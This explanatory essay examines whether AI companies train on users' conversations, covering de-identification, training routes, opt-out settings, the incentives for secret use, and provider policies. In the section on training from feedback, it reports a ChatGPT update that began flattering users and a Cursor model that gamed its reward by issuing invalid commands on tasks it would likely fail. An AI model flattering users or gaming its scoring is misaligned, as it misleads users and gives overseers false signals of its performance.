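# Do AI companies learn from their users' conversations? The incentive, and why it is hard to prove

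## How a conversation can influence an AI model

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are AI systems that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The company that runs the system (the provider) usually keeps conversation data on its own servers. This data consists of what users type or upload, what the system answers, and any ratings users give the answers. Providers use some of it to improve later models.

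Scientists, engineers and lawyers now put unfinished work into AI models every day, and some of the companies that provide them do research in the same fields. Someone who has shared unpublished work with a model for months may reasonably ask how the company could benefit from it. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), called this "a core trust question for AI-assisted science". The company could benefit in several ways, most of which don't involve theft.

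### One conversation, from keyboard to training run

In an invented example, a chemist has spent a year working on a type of battery that fails too early. She pastes her notes into a chatbot, with her name and her student's at the top. The notes describe an unpublished finding that adding 2 per cent of a cheap salt and warming the cell for an hour before its first charge makes it last four times as long. She asks the model why. Its first explanation is wrong, so she corrects it. Its second is good, and she clicks the thumbs-up button under it.

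The provider stores the exchange, partly so that the chemist can find it in her history later. Automated systems check it for breaches of the rules, and people may read it too. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and outside contractors see user content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs each access.

If the chemist's settings allow training, the provider then removes information that identifies her. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company cuts the link between a chat and the user's account, then filters or obscures sensitive data. This leaves de-identified data, which no longer contains names and other identifying details but still contains the ideas. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks eight kinds of text, including names,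 addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI uses a version of it internally. In the company's worked example, the filter masks the names, launch date and file number in a business email, but the email still reveals a product rollout with a revised timeline. Similar filtering would remove two names from the chemist's notes but leave the salt, the 2 per cent, the hour of warming and the result, because none of them identifies anybody.

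In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much information survives this kind of cleaning. They ran medical notes and real chatbot conversations through several tools and split each original record into single claims. To simulate an attacker, they used three paraphrased claims about a person to search for the best-matching cleaned record, then used a language model to rate how much of the original information that record still held. After cleaning with Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal identifiers, 74% remained. Uncleaned text scored only 85%, so the tool had removed little that the test could detect.

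Xin and colleagues were concerned with the privacy of patients and chatbot users, not the secrecy of inventions, but their result probably carries over, since a filter that leaves a medical history readable is even less likely to remove a recipe for a battery. They also tried a stronger method, generating artificial notes with a mathematical limit on how much any one record could affect the output, which left about 10% recoverable. But on a medical exam, a model given those notes did slightly worse than a model given none. Removing the ideas from a text tends to make it less useful for training.

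Finally, the provider decides which cleaned conversations to use, and how. Outsiders know little about this step. In *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes widely about these systems, could not establish whether OpenAI trained its models on raw chats, studied trends in users' questions, or used only the votes on answers. Willison (2026) was still asking what "used to improve model performance" means.

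### What training does

The text a model produces depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training changes these numbers in stages.

In pretraining, the provider runs text through the model, which predicts each next token (a short chunk of text, often part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. One pass over the chemist's notes, among trillions of other tokens, changes the parameters very little. Repeated passages change them more, but providers can remove duplicates before training. Anthropic describes this as one way to make a model less likely to reproduce its training text.

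Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so each one has more influence on the model. *WildChat* (2024) showed that real users' conversations could be used to fine-tune open chatbots. It gathered over a million conversations from people who had agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, and it removed personal identifiers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that later researchers still found sensitive information in the released data.

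In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes several answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI did this with customers' prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Paid labellers wrote good answers to the prompts and ranked the model's attempts. A model trained this way can learn from a user's question without training on the rest of what the user wrote.

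### Five routes from a user's work to a provider's result

With direct access, an employee or an AI agent working for the company looks up the chemist's chat and reads it. The company gets the whole finding at once. People usually mean this route when they talk about theft, and it is the most likely to leave a clear trace, in the form of an access log entry.

Training on a conversation can influence a model even if nobody at the company reads it or has bad intentions. Suppose a chemist discusses a salt that might fix a failing battery. A later model trained on that chat might become slightly more likely to suggest the salt when somebody else asks about the same problem, and neither that person nor the provider would know why. The effect of one conversation used once in pretraining may be too small to matter. It could be larger if the chemist returned to the idea in fifty chats, or if the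 provider picked her conversation for fine-tuning.

A provider can also train on ratings, or on material derived from the text. The chemist's thumbs-up is an expert's judgment that one explanation is better than another, and a written correction from her gives the same information. *WildFeedback* (2024) drew training signals from such remarks in conversations. Its automatic classifier caught about three-quarters of the expressions of satisfaction that human annotators had marked, but fewer than half of the expressions of dissatisfaction. A provider could also turn the chemist's notes into a question ("what treatment keeps this cell from failing?"), with her result as the correct answer, and use it in reinforcement learning. The model would be rewarded for reaching her idea without ever processing her words. Reinforcement learning makes this possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe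 such a practice in their help pages on training.

Aggregate analysis does not depend on any particular user. If forty battery laboratories start asking about the same family of salts in one month, a provider that sorts its chats by topic can see where the field is heading before any results are published. OpenAI tells business customers that data they choose to share helps it identify usage patterns, among other things. Academics have done similar analysis on public data. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) started with about 990,000 WildChat conversations and kept roughly 220,000 after dropping near-duplicates, very long chats and users with fewer than ten sessions. A provider has far more data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be released publicly, and had to repeat its analysis on WildChat so that others could check it.

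The last route is a hint that a problem is worth working on. The hint need not contain any of the solution, and it can come from anywhere, including a conference dinner, a job advertisement, a rumour or the provider's own aggregate analysis. Knowing that a solution exists is valuable when a company can put thousands of AI agents on a problem within hours. OpenAI has said that a rumour helped to prompt its September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In a similar case from computer security, attackers needed only a clue that there was a flaw to find. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reported that his website received attempted attacks about ten minutes after programmers shared a repair for discussion (cited in Willison 2026).

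### What the usual protections close

Users can choose among three main protections. An opt-out is a setting users can choose to tell the provider not to train on their future conversations, and it matters mostly for individuals' consumer accounts. Business accounts come with a contract, and the large providers promise not to train on business data unless the customer agrees. Zero data retention goes further, because the provider agrees not to store conversations after answering them.

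| Route | Opt-out on a consumer account | Business contract | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Open for abuse, support and legal reasons | Narrower, but open while the provider keeps logs | Closed, with exceptions for some features and flagged content |
| Training on the text | Closed for future training | Closed by default | Closed unless the customer opts in |
| Training on ratings or derived material | Closed in part; a rating can reopen it | Closed by default; a rating can reopen it | Closed unless the customer shares data |
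| Aggregate analysis | Largely open | Depends on the contract | Closed for stored text; usage statistics may remain |
| A hint from elsewhere | Open | Open | Open |

The entry on ratings is easy to overlook. Under the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs-up, as the chemist did, may release the entire conversation for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for business customers. Derived material is harder to judge, because a promise not to train on "content" may or may not cover an exam question that somebody wrote after reading that content.

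Zero data retention is the strongest of the three, but not everyone can have it. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) limits it to eligible customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which other software calls its models. OpenAI lists some features, such as file uploads, that store data even for these customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes its consumer plans. By default, Anthropic also keeps conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days to detect misuse spread over many requests, although its *Covered Models* offers some business customers a temporary exemption. A researcher who wants the most capable model may therefore have to accept some storage.

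An opt-out also applies only to future training runs. If the chemist changes her setting in June, the provider can leave her chats out of the next run, but it can't easily take them out of a model it finished in May. Training makes a huge number of small adjustments to the same parameters, so her contribution isn't stored in one place where an engineer could delete it. The sure remedy is to train again without her data, which is very expensive. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that switching the setting off protects old and new chats from future training, but not from runs already in progress or models already trained. Similarly, deleting a chat at OpenAI does not delete a copy that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account.

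### Used, influential, or wrongful

All of these protections are promises, and users have little means of checking whether the provider keeps them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the provider knows how it used the data and the user does not. Wu (2026), in *"We Don't Train on Your Data" Is a Promise*, points out that business customers may get contracts, activity logs and audit reports, but still cannot search the provider's own systems for what happened to one session. Wu's remedy is to run a model on one's own computer, so that there is no provider to trust. The model is weaker, however, and the data is protected only if none of the connected tools sends the text elsewhere.

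The provider may not have the full answer either. It can search its access logs, but once it has cut the link between the chemist's chat and her account to protect her privacy, it can no longer find the training copy by looking up her name. It would have to search for the salt instead, which is harder. Even finding the copy would not fully answer her question, because people who say that a company "used my work" may mean any of three things.

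The plainest claim is that somebody read the conversation or that it changed a model's parameters. Training records could prove this, and statistical tests by outsiders might provide evidence. A stronger claim is that without the conversation, the provider would not have found a particular result, or would have found it later. The ideal proof would be a second model trained identically except for that one conversation, but almost nobody can afford to train one. In practice, people compare the solutions and look for shared steps too peculiar to arise twice by chance. Whether the provider used the work wrongfully is a separate question, which depends on what the chemist agreed to, which settings she had chosen, what the provider promised and what the law required.

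Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose the provider announces a year later that its model has found the salt treatment. Her notes may have been in the training data but made no difference, because the model worked the treatment out from published chemistry. The result may have depended on her notes, but she may have given permission for their use. An employee may have read her chat against company rules and done nothing with it, which would be wrongful but would not have influenced the result. Or a rumour about her lab may have prompted the provider to work on the problem without using her data. Deliberate copying, routine training on permitted data and coincidence could all lead to the same announcement.

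Answers from providers need the same care. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the mathematician Andreas Thom asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on a proof, and he judged that the reply addressed only access. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denied that anyone had looked up the outside mathematicians' data, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. It added that the two sides' proofs differ significantly, which is evidence about influence but does not establish whether the data was used in training.

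## What a provider gains and risks by learning from expert users

A provider has a reason to learn from the chemist's chats only if they contain something it can't easily get elsewhere. They probably do. Journals mostly publish experiments that worked, while her notes also list the salts that did nothing and the warming times that ruined the cell. A competitor with that list could skip months of failed attempts.

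Her corrections are valuable for a different reason. A provider can generate as many questions and answers about batteries as it wants, but it can't cheaply tell which answers are wrong. When the chemist rejects the model's first explanation and says why, she does work that AI companies otherwise pay experts to do. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a press report that Mercor, a start-up that finds such experts for AI labs, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $10 billion.

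Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Echo* that published text covers a small and often biased fraction of what people know how to do. They think most expert knowledge sits in private workflows, where AI tools can now capture it, and speculate that such data could one day matter more than pretraining on public text.

An expert's choice of problem is also informative. Somebody who returns to the same question every evening for two months probably thinks it can be solved. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort started from a rumour, which is much weaker evidence, and according to Axios it used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. A company that spends that much would pay something to know which problems its agents should work on.

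It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) counts customers' conversations and corrections as part of a "data moat" around American providers. It argues that the value of this data depends on how cheaply a rival can get the benefit by querying the finished model and training on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges.

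### What training on conversations has achieved

Most of the public experiments used WildChat, a collection of a million shared conversations from ordinary members of the public. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta, trained one of the company's small open models on conversations from 1,268 of these users. They found that in about 27% of all user messages, and 83% of those after the fifth turn, the user retried a request and told the model what had been wrong.

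The researchers tried two methods. In one, a model read the user's complaint and rewrote its answer, and training then made the rewrite more likely than the original. In the other, the model wrote 64 answers to each request, and a scoring model chose the best and worst using a summary of that user's past preferences. An AI judge then compared the models' answers with the original ChatGPT answers on conversations kept out of training. It preferred the model's answer 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% of the time after training on rewrites.

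Users' feedback accounted for less than half of that gain. When the team repeated the training with rewrites that ignored the complaints, the model still reached 46.3%, so the complaints added less than six points. The second method raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a public test of following instructions, from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same training with no information about individual users raised it to 77.0%. Nearly all of that improvement came from combining the users' real questions with an existing scoring model.

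Raw feedback was also poor training data. The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the users' own conversations and 17.7 on the standard tests when a filter removed bad rewrites, but only about 3 points on either kind of test without the filter.

The part of the experiment closest to expert use relied on simulated users, because no public dataset records real people working through hard problems with a model. These simulated users pointed to the step where a mathematical solution went wrong but did not correct it. Training on 10,000 such exchanges raised average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had originally located the errors, so the result gives a rough idea of how much a model can gain when a user correctly says something like "step 3 is wrong".

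Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from conversations without a separate scoring model. They show the model the user's next message and ask how likely it would have been to write each token of its earlier answer had it known what was coming. The training signal for a token is

log [ P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) ÷ P(token, given the conversation alone) ]

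If a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely once the complaint is taken into account. They get a negative signal, so training makes them rarer. If the user's next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero.

The method raised one model's score on hard mathematics and coding questions from 14.0 to 15.5, and its score on a knowledge test from 62.5 to 63.3, when it used 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Using the same number of randomly chosen conversations lowered the mathematics and coding score to 13.4. Plain fine-tuning on the logged answers cut a smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written the answers. A provider that simply trained a new model on its old chats could make the model worse.

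Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from users' complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model improve answers users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the results. On short questions, one of these smaller models scored 6.86 out of 10 when the stronger model took the complaints into account and 6.38 when it did not. On longer and harder questions, using the complaints lowered the smaller model's score from 28.0 to 23.4. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

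*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the way researchers measure success can miss the value of user feedback. In real conversations, a large model's revised answer fixed the user's problem 70% of the time when the model had not seen the user's complaint and 89% of the time when it had. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Yet when only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

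Their evidence has two weaknesses. They tested revisions within a conversation but did not train a model on them. And on the real conversations, human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic grader that decided whether a problem was fixed, but agreement was strong on a second set of conversations with deliberately planted errors, and feedback helped there too. If their conclusion is right, an expert's correction is most valuable where the model can't recognise the mistake, and automatic tests will tend to understate that value.

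Companies have also trained on feedback from their own products, with mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring model that Meta built from a million examples of whether users had put a heart on an answer. The chatbot version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and too much weight on hearts led to closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The model began to flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI believed the ratings had probably contributed, and began to withdraw the update within three days.

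Programming tools have done better, perhaps because programmers have to keep working with the code. Tencent's system waited until a programmer had finished with a passage, then treated the code left in the file as the right answer, rather than asking for ratings. Dong and colleagues trained a code-completion model on 50,000 such samples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and outside users accepted more too. The team was also improving its filters and its mix of data, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the programmers' knowledge. But 50,000 samples is less than 2% of one day's traffic, since the tool had over 10,000 daily users who each sent about 273 requests a day.

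Cursor, which makes a code editor, works faster still. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect billions of tokens of user interactions, turn them into rewards, retrain its model and release the new version in about five hours. The measured gains were small. Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. For Cursor's autocomplete tool, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* over 400 million requests a day, so even a weak signal from each request may add up.

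None of these experiments tested whether a model can learn an unpublished discovery from a scientist's chats and use it. They mostly improved how models converse, follow instructions and write code. Training on large numbers of carefully filtered conversations is clearly worth money to a provider. The value of training on one chemist's chats is unknown and probably small, unless someone deliberately selects them.

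### When secret use would pay

Let G be what a provider gains by using an expert's work against its promises, p the chance that somebody proves it, and L what the company then loses. A provider that cared only about money would use the work if

G > p × L

Suppose a provider would gain $10 million from using expert users' conversations and lose $2 billion if the use were proven. (All figures in this calculation are invented.) Using the conversations is then profitable whenever p, the chance of incurring that loss, is below $10 million ÷ $2 billion, or 0.5%. A user who can't see the provider's systems may well have less than a 0.5% chance of proving anything, so on these figures a large penalty alone would not deter the provider.

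But insiders could also expose a provider's use of conversations. If each of *n* insiders who know about it has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it with proof, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Invented case | Chance of proof (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Does a $10 million gain cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 0.1% | $2 million | Yes |
| Five insiders | 0.5% | $10 million | Break-even |
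| Fifty insiders | 4.9% | $98 million | No |

The number of insiders involved depends on how the provider learns from chats. One employee can read a chat alone, although the access log may record it. Putting forbidden data into a training run would usually involve the people who collect the data, filter it, run the training and check the result. Any of them might later leave for a competitor or testify in a lawsuit. Automation could reduce the number of people involved, since an AI agent can search stored chats without a team directing it.

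L may also be larger than one user's claim. If a drug company learned that its provider had broken a promise to another customer, it would have reason to leave, and a provider that sells to thousands of businesses could lose many of them over one proven case. Contract damages would add to the loss. If L is $20 billion, the break-even chance falls to 0.05%, and the provider's expected loss exceeds its expected gain even with the single insider in the table.

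These considerations make secret use look like a bad bet for a large provider, but the model leaves out at least two things that point the other way. First, it treats the company as one decision-maker, when employees have their own incentives. An employee who reads a chat without permission weighs a possible promotion against losing their job, and doesn't bear the $2 billion. That employee may find the practice worthwhile even if the company has every reason to forbid it.

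False accusations are unfair to honest providers, and they also weaken the deterrent. If an honest provider can be found guilty by mistake, with probability q, then using the data raises its chance of being found guilty by only p − q, and use pays if G > (p − q) × L. Suppose p is 0.8%, q is 0.4%, and the gain from use is $10 million. The expected loss from use is $16 million, which would deter the provider if honest providers were never found guilty. But an honest provider already expects to lose $8 million, so using the data adds only $8 million to its expected loss, and use pays.

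G is easy to overstate because it should include only what the provider couldn't have obtained otherwise. If the provider's model would have found the salt treatment next month anyway, the chemist's notes save the provider a month and some computing. The gain could still be large if being first brings a patent or a famous result. Some providers now do their own research in mathematics and biology, where being first matters a lot.

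When users have agreed to training, perhaps by leaving a default setting alone, there is no breach to prove, so L is close to zero and even a small G makes training worthwhile. A profit-seeking provider would therefore train heavily on the data it has permission to use and would have much less reason to touch the rest. Most learning from users probably happens this way, in the open, with consent that many of them don't remember giving. That may still be unfair to the chemist, but it involves no secret copying and no guilty employee.

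### Why an honest provider struggles to prove it

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. This is known as Arrow's disclosure paradox. The chemist is in a similar position, although she is buying help rather than selling an idea. She has to disclose her result to find out whether the model can explain it.

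The usual answers to the paradox are patents and confidentiality agreements. A patent would cover her treatment if she filed in time, but nobody can patent a promising approach to a theorem. A business contract that forbids training works like a confidentiality agreement, and it protects her better if she can tell when the provider breaks it.

An expert user usually can't tell whether a provider trains on her conversations. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer can't check even afterwards. For example, when a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, you still don't know whether the old part was faulty. Confidentiality is an extreme credence good, because a chemist would get the same answers at the same price whether the provider kept her notes secret or quietly trained on them.

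This hurts honest providers too. A provider that keeps its promises gives up training data and pays for systems that restrict access, but customers won't pay extra if they can't tell whether the promises are kept. To convince a sceptic, the provider would have to show that the notes aren't in any training set, that no exam questions were derived from them, and that no employee sees them. It could open its records, but they contain other users' private conversations and methods that it hides from competitors, so Arrow's paradox applies to the provider as well. A partial disclosure doesn't prove much, because the provider chooses what to disclose.

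Candour can even count against a provider. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out an indirect contribution from de-identified data. A careful company would write this even if it had done nothing improper, but many readers will take it as a partial admission of wrongdoing, and a flat denial would have sounded better despite being less accurate.

In other markets for credence goods, customers rely on reputation, outside inspection, or a rule that whoever diagnoses a fault may not sell the repair. That rule resembles proposals to keep a provider's research teams away from user data.

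*Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) uses this kind of economics to build a general theory of the danger. The theory concerns what Cao calls an idea unit, the part of a proposal that makes it work, however it is worded. In the chemist's notes, this would be the salt and the warming step. Copyright protects her sentences but not the method they describe. Under the broad licence in the terms of service, the idea then goes through the usual storage, review and training. Cao adds that automated sampling may pick a chat for human review because it is novel or difficult, and that no record would link a later model's answer to that chat.

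Cao expects experts to accept this risk because their competitors use the same tools, and because refusing would hurt them immediately, while any harm from losing an idea is uncertain and delayed. The profit from an idea then goes to whoever has the computers, engineers and customers to exploit it quickly, usually the provider. In the long run, experts might stop sharing their best ideas.

The economics is sound, and the stages Cao describes exist. But Cao offers no experiment or documented case, and says only that the important steps "may" or "could" happen. The weakest claim is that training would enable the model to use a particular novel idea from one conversation. The experiments with real conversations found modest gains in general behaviour, and only after heavy filtering. A provider could deliberately select novel ideas, but particular people would have to decide to do so, whereas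 Cao presents absorption as a by-product of routine operations.

The term "absorption" is also too broad. It would describe training that the chemist agreed to as well as training that broke a promise. Because Cao defines the process as untraceable, a later resemblance that arose by chance would look the same. Cao's remedy, a record that follows each idea through the provider's systems, would help separate these cases, but it would require keeping the link between an idea and its author, which providers now cut to protect users' privacy.

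### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon is a well-documented precedent for a company that serves its competitors and can see their data. It runs a marketplace for outside sellers and also sells goods there itself. It can see which of the sellers' products sell, at what price, and how often customers look at them.

Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own products. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees, that some staff had done so anyway. In one example, an employee obtained a detailed sales report on a car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own. The sales report nominally combined data from several sellers, but one small company accounted for nearly all the sales. Amazon said that this would violate its policies and opened an internal investigation.

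The European Commission had begun its own investigation in 2019. In its preliminary view, published in November 2020, it focused more on routine data flows than on snooping by individual employees. It said that large amounts of sellers' private data went straight into the automated systems Amazon's retail business used to set prices and choose products. Amazon disagreed. In December 2022 the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Amazon and closed the case without a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data, whether individual or aggregate, to compete with them. The promise covered both employees and automated tools, and an independent trustee was to monitor it.

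Amazon's case is close to that of AI providers in some ways. An internal rule did not stop every employee, and aggregated data could reveal a single business. The case also shows how small L can be. Amazon paid nothing in this instance, and most sellers stayed because they had few other places to find as many customers. A chemist can move to another provider more easily, which should make a proven breach more expensive for an AI company. But the evidence would be harder to find, because training turns a conversation into slight changes to billions of numbers, whereas a sales report remains readable after somebody has used it.

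Amazon had the same incentive from 2000, when it let outside sellers onto its site. For two decades that was a good reason for suspicion, but it was not evidence that anyone had opened a seller's report. The documents and the former employees' accounts provided that evidence.

The same applies to the chemist. Her provider stood to gain from using her notes, whether or not it did, and so did every other provider she might have chosen. That incentive can justify some suspicion before anything happens. If the provider then announces the salt treatment, the incentive is no reason for more suspicion, because it would have been just as strong if the model had worked out the answer alone. Her suspicion should grow only with evidence that is more likely if the provider used her notes than if it did not, such as an entry in an access log or one of her odd mistakes appearing in the provider's solution.

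## What company policies say about training on conversations

A large provider's privacy policy and help pages are the easiest evidence to get, because anyone can read them. A company that breaks a promise it made there risks lawsuits and fines. The chemist can find out from these documents whether her provider has permission to train on her notes, although even that takes some work.

### Six American developers in 2025

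*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies that cover the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates these companies hold nearly 90% of the American market. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to any page that covered the chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI.

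The researchers then read the documents and labelled the passages that described practices such as collection, retention or sharing. They did this by hand because they did not trust language models to be accurate. They based most of their categories on California's consumer privacy law, took some from European law, and added others for practices that neither covers, such as using chats as training data. A second member of the team checked each person's labels.

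King and colleagues concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, while business customers are typically exempt. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention the subject. The team relied instead on a notice in the chatbot, where Amazon says it may review and keep conversations to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Their results table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

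How long companies kept chats varied a lot. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google disconnected it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats with no time limit. Meta said it keeps information "as long as we need it".

Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review chats to help train models, and Google warned users not to enter anything confidential. The other companies did not say whether people read chats, but contractors working for one of them, Meta, told reporters that they did and that they routinely saw details that identified users.

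Only Microsoft listed what it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they "may" de-identify data, and the other three made no commitment in the documents the team read.

For most users, removing names probably matters more than anything else on this list. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared their chats. Users minded less if they had consented, or if the chats were anonymous or stripped of personal details. Who received the chats, why, and whether they were about work or health made no detectable difference. The chemist's worry is unusual, because she would mind a competitor having her result even if the competitor didn't know who she was.

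Even trained readers had trouble working out what these policies allow. In their table, King and colleagues list Google as offering a clear way to opt out, but in their text they say it offers none. They also write that Amazon and OpenAI may train on uploaded files, but their table marks this as unspecified for both companies. It is safer to assume that companies train on uploads. King, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, warned that companies may train on sensitive information even when it is in a separate file.

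### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic was the exception when the Stanford team collected its documents, because it trained on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). They cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, its programming agent, when used from those accounts. They don't cover the work, government and education plans or the API, including access bought through Amazon or Google. Users who allow training also let Anthropic keep their data for five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse.

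Anthropic's summary of the announcement says that users "can now opt in", while King and colleagues describe the same change as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions have some basis. Anthropic did ask users to make a choice, but the notice it showed existing users had the training switch already turned on, so in practice anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing it agreed to training by default.

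OpenAI had earlier moved in the opposite direction for its business customers, from opt-out to opt-in. Willison noted in 2023 that the company could use data sent through its API before 1 March of that year for improvements unless the customer had opted out. Since then, it has needed the customer's agreement.

So whether a company was allowed to train on a conversation can depend on its date. Suppose the chemist used a personal Claude account from June 2025 to June 2026 and accepted the new terms as presented. Anthropic had no permission to train on her summer 2025 chats when she wrote them, but accepting the terms gave it permission to train on any chat she started or reopened afterward.

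### Terms in late 2026

The table compares four providers. Google's entries mostly come from anoni.net's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which checked Google's help pages on 8 November. OpenAI's training terms are those it published between March and June 2026. Entries marked 2025 come from King and colleagues and may have changed.

| Provider | Consumer default | Business default | Retention | Effect of feedback |
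|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on | Training off | No fixed limit for some consumer chats (2025); API abuse logs usually up to 30 days | A rating can release the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | Training on unless the user switches it off | Training off | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Ratings can be used for training; a rating can release a business conversation |
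| Google (Gemini) | Training on | Work and school accounts may have different terms | 18 months (2025); 72 hours with activity saving off; up to three years after human review | Feedback is an exception to the off setting |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Training on, but not on the contents of uploaded files (2025) | Typically off (2025) | Not indefinite for most chats (2025) | Not specified (2025) |

Microsoft and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, still had training on consumers' conversations turned on by default in September 2026, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026). Meta's rules on such training differ between countries, and users in the European Union have ways to object to it.

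"Consumer" refers to the type of account and has little to do with its price or how it is used. Google's help pages make no distinction between free and paid personal plans, and Anthropic's consumer terms cover Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. A professor who pays for Max out of a research grant has the same training default as someone on the free plan, while a two-person company with a business account has the stronger protection.

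Opting out can also make a product less useful. Gemini users who turn off the Keep Activity setting stop Google from training on their chats, but they generally lose their saved history too, which makes it hard to continue a long project. Google used the same arrangement for search history until protests forced a change. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a separate training control, to arrive over the following months. The examples in the announcement are Search, Maps and Shopping, not Gemini, so Gemini users may still have to choose between saving their history and keeping their chats out of training.

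OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on full environments, which include more than the conversation. OpenAI warns that neither the ChatGPT settings nor a request through its privacy portal changes this control, so an engineer could opt out in both places and still have it turned on.

Some users also complain that the main switch doesn't stay off. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes a September discussion in which users said theirs had come back on after an app update or a change of plan. Several European users in the same discussion said theirs had stayed off, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The complaints are unverified, and people easily misremember a setting they last looked at a year ago. If the complaints are right, some users have been giving permission without knowing it.

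### How a rating can override an opt-out

The legal scholar Théodore Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in a 2026 study, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* His article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, reports that at least two providers besides Google let one click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's opt-out for the entire conversation, without warning the user at that moment.

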